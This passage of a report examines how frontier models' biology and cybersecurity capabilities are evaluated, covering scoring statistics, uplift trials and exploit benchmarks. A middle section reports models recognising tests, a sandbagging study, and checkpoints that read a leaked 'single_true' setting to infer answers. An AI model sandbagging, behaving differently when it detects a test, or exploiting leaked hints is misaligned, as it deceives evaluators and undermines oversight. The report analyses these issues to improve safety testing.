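Which k to report depends on how the attacker would find out which attempt worked. Pass@k assumes that the attacker can identify the successful attempt without extra effort. A hacker often can, because an attack on a computer either gets in or doesn't. A novice with five different answers about a failed experiment would have to try them in the laboratory, so pass@1 is usually closer to the novice's situation. Pass@1 also matters in cybersecurity when failed attempts might set off an alarm, which is partly why OpenAI used it for a test of attacks on web applications.

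### How much of a difference is luck

On expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 had a pass@5 of 90.5%, plus or minus 12.9 points, and GPT-5.4 had 71.4%, plus or minus 19.8, so the two ranges overlap. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks, but the figures are consistent with a set of only 21, of which GPT-5.5 solved 19 and GPT-5.4 solved 15. GPT-5.5's range extends to an impossible 103.4%. Simple plus-or-minus margins tend to extend past 0% or 100% when there are few tasks and the score is close to either limit.

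The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a success rate, stays between 0% and 100% and is useful for the results that get the most attention, which often come from about ten attempts. Before release, GPT-5.5 completed one of UK AISI's simulated network attacks in 1 of 10 attempts, while the best result on record was 3 of 10. The 95% Wilson interval is about 2% to 40% for 1 of 10, and about 11% to 60% for 3 of 10. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and had four successes in total, chance alone would split the successes at least as unevenly as 1 and 3 about 58% of the time.

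That result was therefore not good evidence that GPT-5.5 was the weaker model. In May 2026, UK AISI reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 as well.

A tester needs about 60 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 10% from one of 30% at the usual 5% significance level. At 100 million tokens per attempt, that could mean 6 billion tokens per model. Testers with a few days of access will often have to settle for ten attempts and a wide confidence interval. They should publish that interval even if every attempt fails, because a model that fails all ten could still have a success rate as high as 28%.

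A narrow margin of error can mislead too. SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 a score of 52.0% on its virology test, plus or minus 0.3 points, after at least ten runs through the questions. That margin is too small to include the luck of which questions were on the test. With 322 questions, a different but equally hard set could easily move the score by five points. Testing how far the result generalises requires new questions, because rerunning the same ones only shows how consistent the model is.

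### Which people to compare it with

A human baseline makes a raw percentage easier to interpret, provided the reader knows who took the test. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with a virology score of 22.1%, which it described as the median expert's score. For Astra, it described 22.1% as the mean of 36 experts and set the threshold at 31%, an estimate of the 80th percentile. Astra scored far above both, so the change did not affect the conclusion, though it could have for a weaker model.

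OpenAI also describes the same expert baseline on the published-protocols test in two ways. The GPT-5.5 card calls 54% the experts' consensus score, while the Astra card calls it the 80th percentile. A consensus score comes from pooling people's answers and a percentile comes from ranking individuals, so there is no reason to expect the two to match. Astra's refusal-adjusted score of 45.37% is below 54%, but readers can't tell whether it fell short of the experts' pooled answers or the 80th-percentile expert.

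Experts often take only part of a test. SecureBio usually gives its specialists a subset of the questions, and on one test the only person to beat GPT-5.5 had answered two questions. UK AISI rates its hacking tasks by how long an expert would need to complete them, but it has timed people on a little over a third of the tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. The longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models, have the fewest human timings.

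The model and the person also have to be tested under the same conditions. Comparing a model's best result in 12 attempts with a person's only attempt favours the model, while giving only the person a web browser favours the person. Comparisons between a model and a person don't measure uplift, which requires a study of people working with and without the model. Such a study is slower and much more expensive than a set of questions.

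### When a score is too high

Weak elicitation, refusals and small budgets all lower a model's score, but other faults can raise it, and a score that is too high isn't a lower bound on the model's capability.

The most familiar one is contamination, where the test material, or something very close to it, was in the model's training data. OpenAI found an example behind Astra's perfect score on the public test of attacks on known flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw, built an attack on that one and got full credit. Remembering published attacks is still useful to a criminal whose target hasn't updated its software, but it is weak evidence that the model can find new ones.

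Testers can protect against contamination by using material that has never been public. OpenAI had scientists write up procedures from their own laboratories and change several steps in anything they had adapted from a publication. It has also obtained unpublished experimental results from companies and academics. Its newer hacking test uses recently disclosed security flaws. These protections are temporary, because the next model's training data may include the results once they are published and the flaws once they are old.

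A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates a strong model from a stronger one. UK AISI's hacking tasks are nearly saturated, so the upper limits of its estimates for the latest models are very uncertain. The effective maximum may be well below 100% if some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answer keys. OpenAI suspects that its test on unpublished procedures is approaching saturation, although Astra's refusal-adjusted score was only 63.46%.

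A saturated test can't show how far above a threshold a model is, though a low score from a future model would still show that the model is below it. A developer whose models all pass therefore needs a harder test, preferably before the current one stops being informative.

Test environments can also leak information about the answers. OpenAI's protein-binding test was meant to hide from the model that exactly one of the five designs would bind. OpenAI later discovered that the name of a setting in the test's computing environment contained "single_true", and that some interim checkpoints had inferred from it that only one design was correct.

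If a model has to mark each of five designs as binding or not binding, there are 32 possible answers, and a random one is right about 3% of the time. The leaked hint that exactly one design binds raises this to 20%, most of the way to the 30% that OpenAI had used as an indicative threshold. The hint evidently didn't raise Astra's published score, which was 0.0%. OpenAI found the leak by reading transcripts and cited it among its reasons for retiring the test. Transcripts are worth reading when a score is far below the guessing rate, as well as when it is surprisingly high, because the model may have misunderstood the format or declined to answer.

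### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is taking a test. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, its results don't carry over to ordinary use. In tests for deception and sabotage, Apollo Research found moderate or stronger signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-5.5's written reasoning in 22.1% of samples, compared with 17.3% for a pre-release checkpoint of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for one of GPT-5.3 Codex. These figures cover only awareness that the models put into words, so the real rates could be higher.

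The worst case for a capability test is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 had an incentive to score below 50% but scored 99.6%. It was the first OpenAI model Apollo had seen pass all of its sandbagging tests without sandbagging. But GPT-5.5 showed awareness of the test in 52% of the samples with the incentive and in none of those without it. In some samples, it identified the test as one for sandbagging or deception. OpenAI acknowledges that this complicates the result. GPT-5.5 may have no tendency to underperform, or it may have recognised what the testers were looking for.

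For Astra, OpenAI doubted that it could reliably detect underperformance if the model tried to conceal it.

Outside researchers have had similar trouble. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests, and the other team had to identify them. After 160 hours of work, without being allowed to train the models, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. It wrongly flagged all three models that had not been trained to underperform. After another 80 hours in which it could train the models, it classified two correctly.

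Training was much better at removing underperformance than at detecting it. Training on one correct worked example from the test restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. This matters less for a capability test, because the tester mainly wants to know how well the model can do. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on examples from the test itself as a precaution. Training on examples from other tests did not work reliably.

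The recommendation is easier for a developer to follow than for an outside tester, who may be unable to train the model. It also rests on a small experiment in which all the sandbagging models came from one base model and people had trained them to underperform. A model that began sandbagging without being trained to do so might respond differently to the recommended training.

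## Testing what the model can do in biology

Evaluators can't test dangerous biology directly, so they rely on several kinds of indirect evidence. Written questions are the cheapest, and a program can put them to every new checkpoint. The most expensive are trials in which people spend weeks at a laboratory bench, some with a model's help and some without. The table starts with the evidence furthest from real misuse and ends with the closest.

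| Evidence | What the testers do | What it adds | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Ask about rare or specialised biology | Whether the model knows what experts know | Whether anyone could use the knowledge |
| Troubleshooting questions | Describe a failed experiment and ask what went wrong | Practical know-how that textbooks leave out | Whether a novice would notice the problem, describe it and fix it by hand |
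| Design tasks on a computer | Have the model predict or design biological molecules, usually with software tools | Whether the model can do a piece of research | Whether the skill carries over to dangerous work |
| Expert probing | Let specialists question the model freely for hours | Strengths and faults that fixed questions miss | How much anyone else would gain |
| Planning studies | Have people write a plan with the model, ideally alongside a group without it | The model's effect on people | Whether those people could carry out the plan |
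| Laboratory trials | Have people do harmless bench work with or without the model | Results that depend on hands as well as answers | Obtaining materials, avoiding detection and handling dangerous agents |

Developers usually have far more evidence from cheap tests than from expensive ones. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI relied on automated tests, red-teaming, an outside assessment by SecureBio and laboratory studies that predated the model.

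### What written questions show

SecureBio's World Class Biology test has 96 open questions on matters that only a handful of specialists know. Astra scored 61.6% on the questions it answered, compared with 67.6% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On SecureBio's test of work with human pathogens, Astra scored 65.9% and Sol scored 66.5%. GPT-5.5 had already outscored the specialists on these tests, so differences of a few points reveal little about the danger.

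OpenAI uses four tests of practical laboratory knowledge to judge whether a model could help a novice. The adjusted scores below count refusals as correct.

| Test | Astra, adjusted | Astra, unadjusted | Indicative threshold | Adjusted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 63.11% | 55.78% | 31% | Above |
| ProtocolQA (published laboratory protocols) | 45.37% | 41.36% | 54% | Below |
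| Tacit knowledge | 90% | 63.33% | 80% | Above |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished procedures) | 63.46% | 48.44% | 36.4% | Above |

Astra passed three of the four, and OpenAI treated it as High. Astra would have passed two without the adjustment, but either result would support a precautionary designation. OpenAI says further laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

OpenAI's strict marking explains why the virology threshold looks low for a panel of experts. Each question has four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Someone who judges each statement correctly 78% of the time would get full credit on about 22% of questions with six statements (0.78⁶), close to the experts' average. At 91% per statement, the figure rises to 57%, close to Astra's unadjusted score. This calculation assumes that the judgements are independent,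 which they won't quite be, but it shows how a moderate advantage on each statement can more than double the final score.

Astra's one failure, on the published protocols, is odd because these should be easier for a model than procedures that have never been online. The human scores mostly explain it. The threshold is almost 18 points higher for the published protocols than for the unpublished ones, while Astra's unadjusted scores on the two tests are only 7 points apart. With different panels of scientists, Astra might have passed both tests or failed both.

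OpenAI is considering retiring the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because it suspects both are saturated or nearly so. Retiring them would leave one test that Astra passed and one that it failed. The High designation could stay, but OpenAI would have fewer ways to show that a later, perhaps smaller, model fell below the threshold.

### Predicting the effect of a biological change

The Critical threshold covers a model that could help experts create a new and highly dangerous threat, or that could do all the work itself. OpenAI expects several obstacles to creating such a threat, including coming up with a creative idea and designing a new pathogen. Its automated tests cover pathogen design.

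Two of the older design tests are being phased out. In the DNA-design test, a computer program estimated how well each sequence would bind to its target, and no laboratory experiment checked the estimates. A model could therefore improve its score by learning the program's mistakes, and this problem would have grown as scores rose.

For Astra, OpenAI used four tests with answers from real experiments. It had used one of them before and added three based on unpublished data:

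- **Gene-therapy virus.** The model studies 5,000 variants of the protein shell of a virus used in gene therapy, with a measurement of how well each one packages its DNA. It then predicts the measurements for another 1,100.
- **Human protein.** The model sees laboratory results for about half of 411 small changes to a well-studied protein and predicts how the others affect its function.
- **Cell entry.** The model predicts how well three newly studied animal viruses can enter cells carrying different mammals' versions of one receptor protein. The researchers had run the experiment with stand-ins that couldn't reproduce.
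- **Evolution.** A virus that infects bacteria evolved in a laboratory alongside a small ring of bacterial DNA, and researchers sequenced both every day for 30 days. The model sees the results so far and predicts which mutations will appear next.

The unpublished data reduce the risk of contamination, a particular worry with the human protein because scientists have studied it extensively. OpenAI also kept the protein's best-known variants out of the questions.

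| Test | Measure | Preliminary cut-off | Best Astra result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-therapy virus | Rank correlation: 1 means a perfect ordering, 0 no relationship | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Human protein | R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Cell entry | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Evolution | Penalty for giving low probability to mutations that then appear; lower is better | 9.40 | 12.58 |

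Astra fell short of all four cut-offs, and OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat the model as Critical. OpenAI also ran the last three tests on a new helpful-only version. That version did slightly better on two and worse on the third, so refusals were probably not hiding a much stronger ability.

Astra missed the cut-off by much more on the evolution test than on the gene-therapy test. If OpenAI averages natural logarithms over the mutations, as is usual, a predictor at the evolution cut-off would give about 24 times the probability that Astra gave to the mutations that actually appeared. On the gene-therapy test, a simple method based on a free protein model scores 0.288, and Astra covered about three-quarters of the distance from that score to the cut-off. However, it did not improve on GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529.

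OpenAI says setting these cut-offs is difficult and expects to change them. For the three new tests, it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. For the evolution cut-off, it also used a statistical baseline built from mutations that recurred in other runs of the experiment, which makes that cut-off better supported than one based on opinion alone.

### How close the design tests come to the danger

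OpenAI reasons that designing a dangerous new pathogen requires predicting what a biological change will do. If Astra predicts poorly in a harmless, tightly defined task, it should do worse in an open-ended, dangerous one. This is a good argument for a model working alone. The human-protein test also makes prediction easier by supplying half the measurements, which nobody designing something new would have.

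The argument is weaker for an expert who uses the model and has a laboratory, because she can make up for poor predictions by testing more candidates. Suppose 2% of her designs work. She has to test 50 to have about a 64% chance of at least one success. If the model's advice raises the rate to 4%, 25 tests give her the same chance. That halves her laboratory work, even though 96% of the designs would still fail and the model would score badly on any prediction test.

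The tests also cover only part of the path. None measures whether the model can come up with a creative idea, which OpenAI lists as an obstacle. The cell-entry test uses only natural proteins with no new mutations, and the evolution test concerns a virus that can't infect people. OpenAI acknowledges that both experiments are some way from the real threat. A high score on them would also have been hard to interpret.

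SecureBio's tests of Astra suggest that a model that predicts poorly could still help an expert in another way, by building and running the specialist biology programs that already make many of these predictions. Astra is getting better at this. When SecureBio asked it to reproduce biological AI models from published papers, the helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance across six tasks, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both versions of Astra that SecureBio tested also produced proteins that met SecureBio's standard for a workable design within the limits on time and computing power. No earlier model in SecureBio's tests had done so.

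SecureBio also tests whether a model could help someone get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The helpful-only version of Astra averaged 0.728, almost the same as the helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.726. But one of Astra's responses was the first to earn full credit on both of the test's criteria. Expert reviewers had doubts about that response's efficiency and reliability, so it may not work in practice. Still, an average can hide a rare success like this, and a patient user could ask many times.

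OpenAI's four results are therefore fairly strong evidence that Astra can't design a new pathogen by itself. They are much weaker evidence about what a skilled team could do if it used Astra to run its software and narrow down its experiments.

### What experts find by asking

Specialists who can ask follow-up questions learn things that a fixed set of questions can't show. Three SecureBio scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours questioning two checkpoints of GPT-5.5. In one exchange, SecureBio gave the model a set of samples and a research aim, and the model proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished follow-up study. It then correctly interpreted two figures from that study.

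The same scientists found faults that would matter to a user who couldn't spot them. The model sometimes attributed a claim to a paper that didn't support it, and it defended the mistake until the expert pointed it out. On dangerous subjects, it usually kept to general concepts and withheld practical detail. SecureBio thought this probably limited how much the model could help novices, but that its advice on research direction and on where projects get stuck might still help an experienced person.

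CAISI, the American government's testing centre, also focused on experts. Working with other parts of the government, it examined whether GPT-5.5 could give biologists technical help in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. According to OpenAI, CAISI found no sign of a broad increase in such capabilities over the helpful-only version of GPT-5. That is useful evidence about the change since 2025, but it doesn't establish how much help GPT-5 could already give or rule out a narrow improvement.

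Evaluators can't establish how often or how much a model helps from twenty-two hours of questions by three people. They have to give other people a task and compare the results.

### Planning with a model

Anthropic has run human uplift trials for several generations of models. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an early version in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, listed no such trial for the six other developers it reviewed, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

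In a group of eight, one unusually able person can noticeably shift the average. A planning trial also measures only what people can write down. But it examines whether the model helps a person make a better plan, which the design tests leave out.

By February 2026, Anthropic was running separate uplift trials on creative biology and on virology protocols, along with expert red-teaming and red-teaming with CAISI. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that PhD-level biologists without weapons expertise attempted tasks with and without Claude Mythos Preview. In a trial built around a catastrophic scenario, no participant wrote a plan that expert graders considered both highly improved by the model and credible to carry out.

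A companion summary, *RSP Evaluations*, reports that at least a dozen experts also tested Mythos Preview directly. They gave its uplift a median rating of 2 out of 4, finding that it saved meaningful time but didn't consistently offer new insights. In the virology protocol trial, participants using the model still averaged 4.3 critical failures.

Mythos Preview tended to make plans too elaborate and couldn't reliably tell workable ideas from unworkable ones. These weaknesses are more reassuring when the user is a novice, who may follow a bad idea for months, than when the user is an expert, who can discard it in minutes and keep the good ones.

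How much this weakness matters also depends on how Anthropic words its CB-2 threshold for novel weapons. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it judged that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, yet it still placed the model below CB-2. For Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic described CB-2 as functionally replacing rare expert talent. A model can speed up a good team considerably without replacing its best scientist. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, so "below CB-2" may mean something slightly different for models released early in the year than for later ones.

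| Model | Finding | CB-1: known weapons | CB-2: novel weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | No plan both highly improved by the model and credible to carry out | Safeguards applied | Not crossed |
| Mythos 5 | Significant help for well-resourced attackers if safeguards are absent | Treated as reached | Not crossed, but a "much less clear judgment" than before |
| Mythos 5.1 | Falls short of replacing rare experts | Reached | Not crossed, "with some uncertainty" |
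| Mythos 5.2 | No plan above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Biology safeguards on the public version | Not crossed |

Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November. It is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, which has stronger biology and cybersecurity safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The Mythos 5.2 system card describes a planning exercise with two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements, with 16 participants in each. The blogger thezvi quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

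Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. The participants had 16 hours, so by that estimate the model made them about seven and a half times as fast, if a working day is eight hours. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in time without it. These figures are opinions about what would have happened without the model, and a comparison group working without it would have tested them better.

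The low feasibility marks are the main reason for caution about those gains. The highest-rated report came from a team of specialists in the field, but no report on any model so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and running computational analysis, but poor at judging how new an idea was or which technical details mattered. The teams also had trouble with the software around the model, which may have lowered their results.

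thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but objects that nobody outside Anthropic knows what result would have put it above. Each model does a little better than the last, and the company then makes a judgement. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, urges Anthropic to expand its studies with people, develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and commission independent risk assessments. The newest automated CB-2 test its reviewers knew of dated from May, three model releases earlier if one counts Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 along with the model that introduced it.

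OpenAI's evidence on Astra, by contrast, has numerical cut-offs, but its design tests involve no people. A developer that wants to rule out that its model could help experts would do well to run a trial with a comparison group and set in advance the feasibility score that would count as a warning.

### Novices in a laboratory

Even when a model supplies plans and answers, someone still has to do the laboratory work. The largest public test of whether models help novices do it is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the leading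 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters.

The participants attempted five harmless tasks that together simulate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals and safety training but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which participants had used a model. The internet group could search the web and watch videos but had no AI tools, which makes it a reasonable stand-in for the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's framework.

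The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate with only the internet, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with models cutting a novice's chances of success to about a quarter or more than doubling them.

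Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without models and 40% with them. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% without models and 27% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The failed predictions are also a reason for caution about tests whose cut-offs come from expert surveys, because the experts overestimated both how well novices would do and how much models would help them.

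The trial did show signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people with models than without got that far. The researchers also pooled the tasks in a statistical analysis and estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the main result.

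The models that the participants used were already outperforming experts on biology tests. Several things in the trial help to explain why so little of that ability reached the bench:

- Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the task of assembling DNA. People with models ordered materials sooner, but they chose the correct ones no more often.
- Four in ten people with models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of the cells might have told the model more than a novice's description.
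- Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Watching someone's hands may teach laboratory technique better than reading about it.
- People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

A troubleshooting test removes most of these difficulties, because an expert has already noticed the problem and described it in the right terms. So there is no known way to convert Astra's 63% on virology questions into a novice's chance of fixing a failed experiment.

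The trial also can't show that Astra is safe. Its participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. They had four hours of training in using AI and couldn't study the tasks outside their sessions. A determined person might practise for longer with a better model. But the laboratory was fully equipped and the tasks were separate, whereas a real attacker would have to find the materials, set up a laboratory and put the whole process together. Two funders, one of them an industry body for AI developers, had representatives on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design.

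OpenAI is right to keep Astra at High on this evidence, since an inconclusive trial of older models doesn't outweigh three results above the thresholds. Repeating the trial with current models would be far more informative, but copying the design would waste much of the effort. If 6.6% of novices succeed without a model, a trial needs about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Evaluators who can't recruit that many could decide before the trial to use progress through the individual steps as the main measure, and could give participants longer to learn to use the model.

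## Testing what the model can do in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity evaluators can test a model on real software, but most tests cover only part of an attack. An intruder has to find a flaw, write an exploit (a program or input that uses the flaw to do something the owner doesn't allow), get into a network and reach something valuable, all without being detected.

| Kind of test | Part of an attack it represents | What it leaves out |
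|---|---|---|
| Isolated puzzles | A single skill, such as breaking a faulty encryption scheme | Choosing a target, linking many steps, defenders |
| Known flaws in real software | Writing an exploit, and sometimes finding the flaw | Targets that have installed the repair, and everything after the break-in |
| Simulated networks | Moving from machine to machine until the attacker reaches a goal | Usually the first break-in, security staff and alarms |
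| Expert-supervised research on real software | Finding unknown flaws and writing exploits for them | Running an operation against an organisation that is watching for one |

OpenAI used all four in some form on GPT-5.5 and placed the model below its Critical level. By the time it tested GPT-6 Astra, the puzzles had become too easy for its models, and the case for rating Astra Critical rests mostly on research on real software.

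### Puzzles and known flaws

Security professionals train on puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They suit automated testing because a program can check the answer. For its harder challenges, OpenAI required at least two linked steps and excluded anything a player could solve by copying a textbook example. GPT-5.5 still scored near the maximum on the professional set, and OpenAI has since stopped using that set.

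The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) cybersecurity puzzles have quickly become easier for models. No model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI also estimates the length of tasks that the best models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long an expert would need. In February 2026, it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later performed well above that trend. The exact rate is uncertain because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, but developers should expect a hard set of puzzles to become easy within a year or so.

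The player of a puzzle also knows that a way in exists, which attackers rarely know. Tests built on known flaws use real software, but they differ in how much information the model gets. For CVE-Bench, a test of flaws in web applications, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 only a general description of the task and withheld the source code, so the model had to find each flaw before exploiting it. GPT-5.5 did slightly better than earlier models. Other tests include a description of the flaw and measure only whether the model can exploit it.

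Test results also depend on what counts as a successful attack. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, object that many tests count a crash, although crashing a program is much easier than taking control of it. Their test uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a description of each flaw, along with the official fix. It can earn credit for 16 separate achievements, from reaching the faulty code to running code of its choice.

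In May 2026, the eight publicly available models that Lee and Brumley tested routinely reached the faulty code and caused crashes. Only GPT-5.5 gained full control, on one flaw, while running in OpenAI's own coding software. Mythos Preview, which wasn't available to the public, gained full control on 18 flaws, a difference that counting crashes would mostly have missed.

Turing (2026), a company that sells AI research services, used a different kind of test, in which each task must produce something a security team could use, such as a repair that doesn't break the software or an attack that works again on a fresh system. The best of six model configurations, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 31.5% of the time. However, 120 of the 200 tasks are defensive engineering, so the low score doesn't show that Sol is weak at carrying out attacks.

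### What a pass on a simulated network means

OpenAI's tests for GPT-5.5 included 15 scenarios on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. The model had to plan an attack, exploit several weaknesses and combine them to reach a goal. OpenAI reports that it passed 14 of the 15 scenarios, a combined pass rate of 93.33%.

It would be easy to read this as a 93% chance of completing an attack. But OpenAI gave the model 16 trials at each scenario and counted one success as a pass. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of success on each trial and the trials are independent. Its chance of passing the scenario is:

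1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81, or 81%

A model that failed nine times out of ten on every scenario would therefore pass about 12 of the 15 on average, which matches the 80% that OpenAI reports for GPT-5.3-Codex. A 16% chance of success per trial would be enough to pass 14 on average. GPT-5.5 may be much more reliable than that, but OpenAI publishes only a pass or a fail for each scenario, so a reliable model and an unreliable one could have the same published result.

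This method also makes small changes between models hard to interpret. GPT-5.4 passed 73.33% of the scenarios, fewer than the older GPT-5.3-Codex. The difference comes from one scenario, which GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 passed but GPT-5.4 failed. Two models with the same 10% chance of success per trial would get different results on a scenario about 30% of the time, so GPT-5.4 may have failed by chance.

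A single success in 16 attempts can still be worth reporting. A criminal with hundreds of possible victims could profit from a tool that works one time in ten. The same tool would be less useful to someone trying to break into one closely watched bank, because each failure may alert the bank. Developers should publish the number of successes for each scenario so that readers can consider both cases.

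UK AISI's main simulation is harder to pass by luck. It represents a company network, and the attack has 32 steps that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Before its release, GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts. If a model had only one try at each step and the steps were independent, it would need to succeed at about 93% of them to finish one time in ten, and at about 96% to finish three times in ten. Models can often retry a failed step, so actual completion rates don't follow this calculation exactly, but small improvements in reliability can produce large increases in completed attacks.

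For this reason, the institute also counts the steps a model completes. In AISI's April tests, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 16. Opus 4.6 never finished, so counting only completed attacks would have scored it zero, the same as a model that got stuck at the start.

The simulation includes weaknesses common in real companies, such as reused passwords and software missing the latest security updates. It begins after the attacker has gained access to the network, and UK AISI notes that it has no active defenders, defensive tools or penalties for setting off alarms. From GPT-5.5's result, AISI concluded that the model might be able to attack small company networks with weak security by itself once someone had given it access, but drew no such conclusion about well-defended networks.

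*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), a set of experiments with AI agents as both attackers and defenders, suggests that leaving out defenders makes a large difference to test results. It reports that attacking agents succeeded 41% to 100% of the time on undefended networks, but only 0% to 55% of the time when other agents defended the networks. The defending agents all worked from the same general instructions, which were not tuned to the network they were protecting. A professional security team might do better or worse. Still, an attacker that succeeds half the time against a defended network would worry most companies.

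OpenAI's scenarios do include some defences. In one, the network temporarily locks the model out if it triggers too many defences at once. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 both failed that scenario, and GPT-5.5 passed it. The result is meaningful, but at least one success in 16 trials of a single scenario is weak evidence that the model can evade detection.

### Why GPT-5.5 stayed below Critical

OpenAI has two conditions for the Critical level, one on zero-day exploits and one on new kinds of attack. Both involve hardened systems, whose makers have added layers of protection, so tests on puzzles and poorly defended networks can't show whether a model meets either condition. OpenAI therefore gave the most weight to an open-ended test called VulnLMP, in which GPT-5.5 looked for unknown flaws in widely used, hardened software, including browsers.

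GPT-5.5 had access to source code, testing tools and a large amount of computing time, and some of its research campaigns lasted several days. It found credible flaws in hardened programs and in some cases gained limited control over what a program did. It never produced a complete exploit, even though people supervised and redirected the campaigns over time. According to OpenAI, the model could search widely but had trouble deciding which leads deserved more work and turning a crash into something an attacker could use.

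Irregular, an outside security company, found that GPT-5.5 was strong but had similar limits. The model solved 7 of Irregular's 11 long attack scenarios at least once, but its average success rate across them was 26%. On shorter tasks, it averaged 98% for simulated network attacks, 92% for finding and exploiting flaws, and 54% for evading detection. Irregular also saw weaknesses in operational security, the practice of hiding an attacker's identity and activities.

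CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found that GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on puzzles and on a test of finding flaws. But when its specialists, who already knew how to attack systems, worked with the model directly, they saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex.

These results support OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-5.5 could not develop zero-day exploits for many hardened systems. They provide weaker support for its conclusion that the model could not devise new kinds of attack, which OpenAI based largely on the model being poor at finding and exploiting new flaws. But an attacker can get into a hardened organisation without a new flaw, by using stolen passwords or going through a careless supplier. To test for such attacks, OpenAI would need to let the model choose its own approach against a simulated organisation with good defences.

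### Astra's perfect score

Four months after Lee and Brumley's results, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest level of reasoning that OpenAI tested. OpenAI gave the model five attempts at each of the 41 flaws and awarded full marks if any attempt ended with the model running its own code.

This was weak evidence that Astra had reached Critical, partly because OpenAI had found contamination in the test. Even without contamination, a perfect score would not have been enough, because the model received a description of each flaw and its repair, while the Critical threshold concerns flaws that nobody has told it about. The test also used the browser's script engine without the rest of the browser and its protections.

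To reduce contamination, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 high-severity flaws in the same engine. All of them became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. OpenAI reports that Astra gained full control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text. This was a substantial improvement on a model that already needed strong safeguards, since OpenAI had rated Sol High.

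The new version still gave Astra known flaws, because OpenAI wanted to measure how well the model could exploit them. During the test, Astra also found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an exploit. Those two discoveries were better evidence for the Critical designation than the test score.

OpenAI's other tests pointed in the same direction:

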